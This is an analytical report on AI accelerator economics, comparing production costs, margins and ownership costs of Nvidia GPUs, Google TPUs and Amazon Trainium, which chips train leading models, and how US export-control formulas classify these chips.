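Nvidia doesn't publish what its chips cost to make, but Epoch AI puts the plausible range for the B200 at $5,700 to $7,300. Tom's Hardware reported that an analyst at Raymond James estimated about $6,000. Changes in memory prices are a larger source of uncertainty. Epoch AI assumed about $15 per gigabyte, but Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) say in *AI Value Capture* that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026. The price of high-bandwidth memory may have risen less, since chip companies negotiate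 their own contracts for it. If it doubled, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make.

### How much of the saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin

Gross margin is the share of the price that remains after production costs. Nvidia's gross margin on the B200 is around 80% at the reported price of $30,000 to $40,000. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the older H100 above 85%. Nvidia's margin for the whole company is lower, at about 73%, because it also sells servers and other equipment, probably at lower margins.

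Not all of the roughly $30,000 between production cost and price is profit, since Nvidia also has to pay for research and software. Its chief executive put spending on its modern GPU designs at more than $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. $10 billion spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell GPUs in Epoch AI's cost model is $2,000 to $2,200 per chip, a small part of that gap.

Google still pays a margin on its TPUs because it buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's plans into a detailed chip design and has TSMC manufacture it. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin at about 60%, so Google pays around $12,000 for an Ironwood that costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Other analysts' estimates of the price range from $8,000 to $13,000. Amazon owns a chip design company and pays its outside partners much less, so its Trainium2 costs about $4,000.

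The next table divides these costs by each chip's rated speed, expressed as a multiple of the H100's. The speeds and the B200's price come from a sales table by Epoch AI, and the Ironwood production cost is the midpoint of the range above.

| Chip | Rated speed (H100 = 1) | Production cost | Price to buyer | Production cost per H100 of speed | Price per H100 of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | $6,400 | $37,000 | $2,530 | $14,600 |
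| Google Ironwood | 2.33 | $5,050 | $12,000 | $2,170 | $5,100 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | – | $4,000 | – | $5,900 |

For the same rated speed, Google pays about $9,500 less for Ironwood than someone who buys a B200. Only about $370 of that, or 4%, comes from cheaper production. The rest comes from paying Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's. Both production costs are uncertain, so Ironwood may not be cheaper to make at all. At the lowest reported B200 price of $30,000, production's share of the saving is still only about 5%.

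Google has to pay its own chip designers, but it can easily afford to because it saves about $24,000 for every B200 it replaces. Even if Ironwood had cost $10 billion to design, Google would break even after about 450,000 chips, a little over half the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

A low TPU price is therefore poor evidence that purpose-built circuits are inherently cheaper. A company that could design a good GPU and buy it at Broadcom's margin would save nearly as much. The saving also depends on Nvidia's prices, which Nvidia can change. If it halved the price of a B200 to $18,500, its gross margin on the chip would still be 65%. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before using any TPUs, because Nvidia prefers investing in important customers to cutting its prices openly. If their reading of the deals is right, some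 large buyers pay much less than the figures above suggest.

### What the chips cost to run

A purpose-built chip can also cost less to run. Epoch AI lists Ironwood at 960 watts and Nvidia's B300 at 1,400. Running constantly for five years at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the B300 would use about $4,900 of electricity and Ironwood about $3,400. The $1,500 difference is small compared with the $31,000 gap between their prices.

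Efficient chips can still be worth more than the money they save on electricity. An operator with a fixed power supply can run more computing capacity by using them, whatever the electricity costs. Patel and colleagues say power was the main limit on how fast Google could install TPUs in late 2025.

TPUs may also save money on networking, because the direct links between them reduce the number of switches a system needs. Patel and colleagues consider Google's network cheaper than most alternatives, even though some of its optical parts are expensive.

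Total cost of ownership is a chip's purchase price plus the cost of running it over its useful life, which Patel and colleagues put at four to five years for GPU systems. They estimate that an Ironwood chip costs Google 44% less to own than a GPU in a GB200 system, with about 10% less rated speed and memory bandwidth. Outside customers also pay Google's margin, but their hourly cost is still up to 30% lower than for a GB200 and 41% lower than for a GB300.

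The outside customer they have in mind is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and agreed in 2025 to use a million TPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of them in finished racks for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google for $42 billion, at $1.60 per chip per hour. The rental comes to $70,000 per chip, which covers about five years at that rate.

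These figures cover the cost of a chip from the factory to the end of its life. The five-year figure for the GB200 below is calculated from the 30% difference. The low end of the GB200's rack price comes from the bank HSBC, as reported by Epoch AI.

| Stage | Ironwood | GB200, per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chip | about $5,000 | about $6,400 |
| Buying the chip | $12,000 | $30,000–40,000 |
| Buying it in a finished rack | $25,000 | $36,000–49,000 |
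| Using it for five years | $70,000 | $100,000 |

An Ironwood chip costs roughly a third as much as a B200 to buy, but 70% as much to use for five years. The gap is smaller for use because both chips need servers, buildings and electricity, and because Google adds a margin for outside customers.

### How far to trust the comparison

Cost per hour matters less to a buyer than cost per unit of useful work, which depends on utilisation. Patel and colleagues assume that a GB300 achieves 30% of its rated speed in training, while Google or Anthropic could achieve 40% on Ironwood. One reason for the gap is that Nvidia rates its chips at clock speeds they can't sustain. In tests with ideal matrix multiplications, Nvidia's Hopper GPUs reached about 80% of their rated speed and Blackwell GPUs reached over 70%.

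With Ironwood at 40% utilisation and the GB300 at 30%, they conclude that the same useful work costs Google 62% less on Ironwood and Anthropic 52% less. Ironwood has 92% of the GB300's 8-bit rating, so at these utilisation rates it does 1.23 times as much useful work. It costs Anthropic 59% as much per hour, so the same work costs 0.59 ÷ 1.23 = 0.48 times as much. The table repeats the calculation for lower Ironwood utilisation, with the GB300 still at 30%.

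| Ironwood's utilisation | Google's saving | Anthropic's saving |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62% | 52% |
| 30% | 49% | 36% |
| 20% | 24% | 4% |
| Break-even point | 15% | 19% |

Google therefore has a lot of room for error, rather more than Anthropic. The 2026 MLPerf results suggest that 40% was a little optimistic relative to Nvidia's 30%, because Ironwood and the GB300 did about the same amount of work per chip. On that basis, Anthropic would still save about 41% and Google about 53%.

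They may not apply to other customers. Anthropic employs former Google engineers who know how to write fast code for TPUs, and a company without such people would have to hire them or accept lower utilisation. The $1.60 price is also an estimate, at the lower end of what Patel and colleagues had heard. Google's list price for the older and much slower Trillium was $2.70 per hour, about what they estimate a GB300 costs. They say no major customer pays that, but a small one might pay something close to it. (It would also pay more than cost for a GB300.)

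The comparison also concentrates on training with 8-bit numbers, which favors Ironwood. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory and Ironwood has 192, so Anthropic saves only 11% per gigabyte, and the cost of memory matters for AI agents with long histories. An 8-bit comparison also leaves out the GB300's much faster 4-bit arithmetic.

### Rubin and the eighth-generation TPU

SemiAnalysis sells its comparison of Rubin and TPU 8 to subscribers, but it has published some figures for Rubin. Nishball and colleagues estimate that equipment costs rise only from $37.40 per watt for a GB300 system to $38.10 for a Rubin system, while performance per watt more than doubles. Equipment for a given amount of performance therefore costs about half as much. If running costs fell in proportion, Rubin would eliminate most or all of Ironwood's advantage for customers like Anthropic.

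TPU 8 is also better than Ironwood, so this doesn't settle which of the new chips is cheaper. Nishball and colleagues also think Nvidia could charge more for Rubin without losing customers, for example by selling part of the system's memory separately at a 60% margin. They expect buyers to care more about getting chips at all than about getting the cheapest ones, because demand for computing power is well above supply.

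A chip's age can affect its costs much more than its type does. In SemiAnalysis' inference tests, the best GB300 system produced 17 times as many tokens as the best H100 system with 8-bit numbers, and 32 times as many when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. Owning a GB300 costs only about 70% more per GPU, so each token costs a tenth as much with 8-bit numbers and about a nineteenth as much with 4-bit numbers. Software accounts for part of that gain. On a B300 running the DeepSeek R1 model, better software alone raised output from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second.

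## Which chips train and run the leading models

Companies have trained leading AI models on Nvidia's GPUs and on Google's TPUs, and Anthropic uses both along with Amazon's Trainium. A company's own statement is the best evidence of which chips it used, but these statements usually cover a single model that newer ones soon replace. The table gives one statement for each of six model families and the hardware that the newest models in each family probably use.

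| Models | What the developer has said | Probable hardware for the newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs (November 2025) | TPUs |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Claude runs on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs (September 2025) | All three, in unknown proportions |
| GPT (OpenAI) | OpenAI trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex on Nvidia GB200 systems (February 2026) | Nvidia GPUs for training, mostly Nvidia GPUs for inference |
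| Grok (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 Nvidia GPUs (July 2025) | Nvidia GPUs |
| Muse (Meta) | Meta trained Llama 4, from its previous family, on H100s (April 2025) | Mostly Nvidia GPUs |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s (December 2025) | Nvidia GPUs |

The entries in the right-hand column are inferred, because none of these statements covers the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The inferences for Google and OpenAI are fairly safe. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses TPUs both to train and to run its models, according to Epoch AI. Hertz (2026) wrote in *Meet Jalapeño* that OpenAI had until then run its models primarily on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's annual report also says that one "AI research and deployment company" brought it a meaningful amount of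 revenue by renting GPUs from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

Inference is moving to other chips sooner than training. OpenAI began running a small coding model on Cerebras wafers in February 2026. Microsoft's Maia 200 chip will run OpenAI's GPT-5.2, among other models, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

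Muse is the least certain case. Meta designs its own chips, called MTIA, but probably used them for little of the work on Muse. According to IEEE ComSoc, the MTIA 300, which entered production in mid-2026, is meant for training ranking and recommendation models, and the versions designed for generative AI come later. Some of the work may have run on Google's TPUs, since Meta began renting computing power from Google in late 2025 and SemiAnalysis names Meta as a large TPU customer.

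### How Anthropic uses three kinds of chip

Anthropic owns almost none of its hardware, and at the end of 2025 it rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips. It also estimates that Trainium2 plausibly used more than half of the electricity available to Anthropic's fleet.

The estimate of Anthropic's whole fleet relies on a figure from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters as much as OpenAI. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips could explain part of the difference, as could Anthropic adding most of its capacity late in the year. OpenAI's figure may also be wrong.

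In 2026, Anthropic added a large number of Nvidia GPUs by agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre its competitor xAI had built, and part of Colossus 2. The price is up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic seems to take whatever suitable computing power it can get, which fits a market where demand exceeds supply.

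None of this shows which chips trained a particular Claude model. A company with three kinds of chip could train on one and use the others for inference, or it could change that arrangement from one model to the next.

### Each chip family's share of computing power

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent has the same rated 8-bit speed as one Nvidia H100, so a million Ironwood TPUs, each rated at 2.3 times the H100's speed, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The shares below are calculated from Epoch AI's rounded totals, and the Trainium2 figure is calculated from Amazon's disclosure of 1.4 million chips.

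| Chip family | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | over 13 million | about two-thirds |
| Google TPUs | almost 4 million | about a fifth |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 0.9 million | about 5% |
| AMD GPUs, Huawei Ascend and others | the remainder | about a tenth |

Chip companies rarely publish sales by model, so Epoch AI estimates them from financial data. For Nvidia, it divides revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. This gives 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive has claimed. For TPUs, it divides Google's payments to Broadcom by an estimated price per chip. Most of the ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it, and Epoch AI is least confident about Trainium.

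Converting every chip to H100s by rated speed adds a different kind of error, because it ignores software quality and memory. AMD's MI300X counts as 1.3 H100s however well its software works. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is more often the limit. It can mislead badly for inference, as Blackwell's much larger share of agent capacity showed.

Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, more than any other company and a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up about three-quarters of that, while the other large cloud companies relied mostly on Nvidia (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* makes the same comparison). Google's other chips came to about 1 million H100-equivalents, less than half of Meta's 2.3 million. Without TPUs,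 Google would probably have bought more GPUs, but at Nvidia's prices it could have afforded fewer chips overall.

Google owned the most chips, but its AI laboratory may not have had the most computing power. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, whose users include outside customers, and some of the rest runs services such as recommendations. The next table shows how much computing power each developer had for research, training and inference in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

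| Developer | Estimated H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nvidia GPUs |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Trainium2, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Nvidia GPUs |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Nvidia GPUs |

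OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable ones because the company has disclosed its electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles the mix Nvidia sells. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bills gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

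### How fast capacity is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, it grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. The total stock, which includes earlier purchases, roughly tripled in 2025. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers were between two generations of GPU. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, the newer generation, by July 2026.

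Single sites have grown even faster. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, and that a campus of purpose-built Trainium chips in Indiana was the largest for a time. Companies can therefore build very large systems from purpose-built chips as well as GPUs.

TPU shipments have recently grown faster than the market. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. That is about half the computing power of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025.

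Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* reports a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. In the same forecast, shipments of custom chips grow 44.6% and shipments of GPUs from companies like Nvidia grow 16.1%.

### TPUs for outside buyers

For years, outside companies could use TPUs only by renting them through Google's cloud. Google now also sells complete TPU systems for customers' own data centres and offers TPUs through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Anthropic is the most important buyer. Anthropic said its April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom covers roughly 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 (City AM, *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*). Broadcom put the figure at 5 gigawatts (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

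Before those chips arrive, Broadcom plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of Ironwood to Anthropic in 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). Each Ironwood needs about 1,670 watts, including Epoch AI's allowance for servers and other equipment, so 1 gigawatt can run about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more computing power than Anthropic's estimated fleet had at the end of 2025.

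If these plans go ahead, many TPUs will soon be in data centers that Google doesn't operate. A regulator could then no longer rely on Google alone to locate them.

### OpenAI's first chip

OpenAI, Nvidia's best-known customer, has also turned to Broadcom. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, the inference chip whose test results appeared earlier. OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom helped turn it into a working product, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI says it went from design to production in nine months, with help from its own AI models. Hertz says the nine months ended at tape-out, when a company sends its finished design to the factory, and making the first chips takes months more. Either timeline would be quick for a company's first chip.

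Broadcom has a contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027. That equals about two-thirds of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but will be a much smaller share of its capacity in 2027. Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference*. Because Jalapeño is built for inference, OpenAI will presumably keep training its models on GPUs for now.

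### What the sellers claim

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that a company that designs a chip around its own language models "will outperform any GPU". He said that Jalapeño beats Nvidia's Blackwell systems at inference and runs leading models at half the cost of a GPU, and that Google's TPU 8i at least matches Rubin. Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, claims that Google's new TPUs have 2.7 times better price-performance for training and 80% better for inference. He gives no baseline in his published remarks, so he may have been comparing them with Google's previous TPUs instead of Nvidia's GPUs.

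Nvidia argues that programmable chips are worth more because they can do more. In November 2025, after reports that Meta might buy TPUs, it said publicly that GPUs were more versatile than ASICs and that its platform was the only one that ran every AI model. The business site Verdict makes a similar case for buyers who are still experimenting, because GPUs work with more software and in more places. But it describes TPUs as mainly limited to Google Cloud, which is no longer true.

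All three companies have a commercial interest in their claims, which conflict less than they seem to. Tan is talking about a company that knows its workload and needs enough chips to justify the cost of designing them. Nvidia's argument matters most to a company that doesn't know what it will run in three years, or that may want to sell or rent out its chips. Colossus 1 supports Nvidia's argument, because xAI built it for Grok and could then rent all of it to a competitor. Tan's claim about "any GPU" is too strong, though. Microsoft also knows its own workloads, yet Patel and colleagues described its chip programme as struggling, and in the MLPerf results Ironwood was roughly equal to the GB300 and well behind Rubin.

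### Whether the type of chip affects capability

Nothing so far suggests that chip type affects how capable a model is when developers have the same amount of usable computing power. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. OpenAI relies mostly on GPUs and Anthropic on a mixture of GPUs and purpose-built chips, so it seems developers can build leading models with either approach.

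That comparison is weaker than it looks because Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.1 mainly on GPUs. Gemini is better evidence that GPUs aren't necessary, because Google says it trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at programming with AI agents. TPUs probably aren't the reason, since Anthropic uses them too.

There is also a good technical reason to expect little difference. A model's answers depend on its weights and the arithmetic, and a GPU and a TPU do the same multiplications apart from rounding. Anthropic runs the same Claude models on all three kinds of chip and says it aims for equal quality on each. In August 2025, a configuration error on its TPU servers made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic fixed the fault in its software and kept using TPUs. Such mistakes can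 temporarily make a model worse without limiting what the chip can do.

Usable computing power matters because companies with the same rated computing speed can use different shares of it. Chip type can therefore affect capability indirectly, through how many chips a company can afford and power, and how well its software runs on them. A developer limited to chips that are expensive, scarce or hard to program will probably train weaker models, even if each useful operation contributes as much as it would on other chips.

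Comparing only five companies can't isolate the effect of their chips, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Based on the ranges above, Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from half to twice as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Outsiders don't know how each company divides its chips between experiments, final training runs and customers, though OpenAI split its capacity roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. The companies also differ in their data, algorithms and staff, and they didn't choose their chips at random. Google had years of AI research and its own chip designers before it trained Gemini.

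To test whether the type of chip affects the finished model, a developer could train the same model twice, once on GPUs and once on TPUs, with the same data, number of operations and number format. It would repeat each run with different random starting weights, because two runs on identical chips also produce slightly different models. If the GPU and TPU models differed no more than the repeats did, the chip would have made no measurable difference. Running the test at several model sizes would show whether a difference appears as models grow. Anthropic is in a good position to do this because it already has the chips and the software.

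MLPerf comes closest so far to a direct comparison, since Ironwood and the GB300 both trained DeepSeek-V3 to the required quality, but its runs are very short. OpenAI will soon be able to run the same weights on Jalapeño and Nvidia's GPUs and compare the answers, which would test inference but not training.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss the slower effect that Hooker described, in which researchers come to prefer designs that suit their chips. To detect that effect, someone would have to compare what researchers invent after years of working with different hardware. GPUs and TPUs are both best at large matrix multiplications, so they probably lead researchers to prefer similar designs.

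## How export rules measure a chip

Whether an AI chip needs a US export licence depends mainly on its rated speed and on that speed divided by the area of its silicon. The thresholds are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes these rules, includes the full text of the entry in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS has since changed who needs a licence, most recently in November 2026, but legal summaries by National Law Review (2026) and in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) mention no change to the formulas or thresholds.

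### The formulas and thresholds

The rated speed goes into a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

```
TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second (in trillions) × bits per number
performance density = TPP ÷ die area (in square millimetres)
```

The 2 is there because a multiply-add, such as 5 + 2×7, is two operations. Data sheets already count this way, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the number of bits. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

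If a chip supports several number formats, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Speeds that rely on sparsity don't count, which halves some of Nvidia's headline figures. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input, the operation counts as 16-bit. BIS goes by the highest speed the manufacturer claims, even if real programs never reach it.

The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern chips. Memory stacks therefore don't count, and a company can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon from an old factory.

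| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Paragraph a covers the most powerful data-centre chips, while paragraph b covers weaker ones that are still suitable for training large AI systems, according to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023). Data-centre chips in paragraph b may qualify for a licence exception, which lets the exporter notify BIS before shipping to China instead of applying for a licence.

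A note to the entry lists GPUs, TPUs, ASICs, field-programmable logic devices (the family that includes FPGAs) and several other kinds of processor. The same thresholds apply to all of them, so regulators and exporters don't have to decide whether Nvidia's latest chip still counts as a GPU.

The entry treats a chip differently if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. Neither paragraph covers such a chip if its TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, the entry covers it, but the chip may qualify for the same kind of licence exception.

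### The formula applied to eight chips

The table uses the manufacturers' rated speeds without sparsity. A dash means the density can't affect the result.

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Paragraph a |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below every threshold that matters |
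| Google Ironwood | 4,614 × 8 | 36,912 | undisclosed | – | Paragraph a |
| Google TPU 8i | 10,100 × 4 | 40,400 | undisclosed | – | Paragraph a |
| Groq, first chip | 750 × 8 | 6,000 | 725 | 8.3 | Paragraph a |
| Intel Stratix 10 NX (FPGA) | 143 × 8 | 1,144 | – | – | Below 1,600, so outside the entry |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | Paragraph a, with a possible exception |
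| Nvidia RTX 5090 D (gaming) | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 750 | 6.3 | Outside the entry as a gaming chip |

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a die the same size as the H100's but much less working arithmetic hardware. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is below 3.2. Nvidia's L20 and L2, made for the same market, are also just below other thresholds. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912, so its density must be below 3.2, and it is 3.14. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the 1,600 minimum at which density starts to matter.

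The Groq chip's classification depends on the number format. At 16 bits, the chip does 188 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 3,008 and a density of 4.1, which would put it in paragraph b. But its higher speed with 8-bit whole numbers puts it in paragraph a.

An FPGA's speed depends partly on which multipliers are counted. The Stratix figure covers the chip's built-in matrix units, but a buyer could make more multipliers out of lookup tables. These take up so much space that they probably wouldn't raise the figure to 1,600. BIS does not exempt FPGAs, which have so far fallen outside the controls because they are slow at this arithmetic.

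The two gaming GPUs show the effect of the data-centre note. Nvidia reduced the RTX 5090 D's speed just enough to get below 4,800. If Nvidia sold the same chip for data centres, its density of 6.3 would put it in paragraph a.

### Why BIS kept changing the test

The original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied to a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia responded, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, by releasing the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but had slower links. The A800 had the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, which exceeded the TPP threshold, but the rule did not apply to it because its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second.

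The rule covered link speed because training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly. This criterion also kept the rule from covering gaming GPUs, which were fast but had slow connections. But a chip had to meet both criteria before the rule applied, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing only one, and it chose the one that reduced performance less for customers.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link criterion and kept the TPP threshold of 4,800. That threshold alone would have encouraged buyers to combine many smaller chips, so BIS added performance density, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. If a designer cuts an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 16,000 into four, each quarter has a TPP of only 4,000, but its density is still 20, so it remains in paragraph a. The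 designer would have to cut the chip into 11 pieces to get the TPP of each below 1,600, and then reconnect them.

A designer can also lower the density by using more silicon, but this is expensive. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need more than 3,000 square millimetres to keep its density below 1.6. A factory can't normally make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so the chip would need four large dies to provide less than a third of an H100's arithmetic performance.

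Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) also describes a "gray zone" for chips that came close to the limits. Exporters had to notify BIS about these chips, and BIS could later restrict them. The H20 fell below even that zone. Because the 2023 rule no longer covered link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second.

Until late 2024, the hardware controls focused on processors, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. A Chinese company that designed its own processor could still buy foreign memory for it. In December 2024, BIS added paragraph c to the entry to cover high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that exporters can generally still sell HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, but not HBM2e or anything newer.

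Paragraph c, the memory rule, covers memory sold separately, but not memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The H20 can read its 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100, but neither the memory rule nor the processor rule covered it.

In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It informed Nvidia of the requirement directly instead of rewriting 3A090, so the H20 still appeared exempt under the published formula.

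The government changed its mind within months. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

### The 2026 terms for the H200

In December 2025, the US government agreed to allow sales of the far more powerful H200 to approved customers, in return for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now considers applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The chip's TPP must be below 21,000, and its total DRAM bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. (DRAM is the ordinary kind of computer memory, and high-bandwidth memory is a type of it.)

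| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,136 | 4,900 | yes |
| Groq, first chip | 6,000 | none | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no |
| Google TPU 8i | 40,400 | 8,601 | no |

BIS names the H200 and MI325X as examples, and it seems to have chosen both limits to leave a little room above the MI325X. A chip has to be below both limits to get the easier treatment, so this time a company can't qualify by reducing only one of the two numbers. Halving the B200's memory bandwidth, for example, would leave its TPP at 36,000, which is still over the limit.

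The terms also make an independent American laboratory responsible for the measuring. Before each shipment, it must test a sample of the chips in the United States and confirm their speed, memory and link bandwidth. Chips shipped from other countries don't qualify for the case-by-case policy, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China.

BIS also limits quantities. For each product, a company's exports to China and Macau can't exceed half the total TPP it has shipped to American customers. This rule is simple to apply to Nvidia, which sells its chips. Amazon mainly keeps Trainium chips in its own data centres and rents out access, so on a literal reading its shipments to customers, and therefore its export allowance, might be close to zero. The quantity limit could keep Trainium3 out of China even though the chip passes both technical limits.

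### What the rules mean for Nvidia's best GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the highest TPP available in the United States with the highest that Nvidia could export under each set of rules. When their data end, in 2025, the B300 had the highest TPP available in the United States, and their ratios imply that it was about 56,000.

| Rules | Best exportable Nvidia GPU | B300's TPP lead | B300's lead in TPP per dollar |
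|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H800 | 3.54 times | – |
| 2025 | H20 | 23.6 times | 5.16 times |
| After the H200 decision | H200 | 3.54 times | 2.57 times |

The first and last rows match because the H800 and H200 have the same AI arithmetic speed as the H100. Measured in TPP, the H200 decision reversed all the tightening of the rules since 2022. The gap is smaller per dollar than per chip because a B300 costs more than the older chips.

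The figure of 23.6 depends on the H20 being available. After April 2025, Nvidia couldn't export it to China without a licence, which left the L20 as the better of the two designs that remained unrestricted. The B300's TPP was about 29 times the L20's 1,912.

A fixed limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years. If TPP kept doubling at that rate and the limit stayed the same, a 3.54-fold gap would grow to more than 7-fold in about 17 months.

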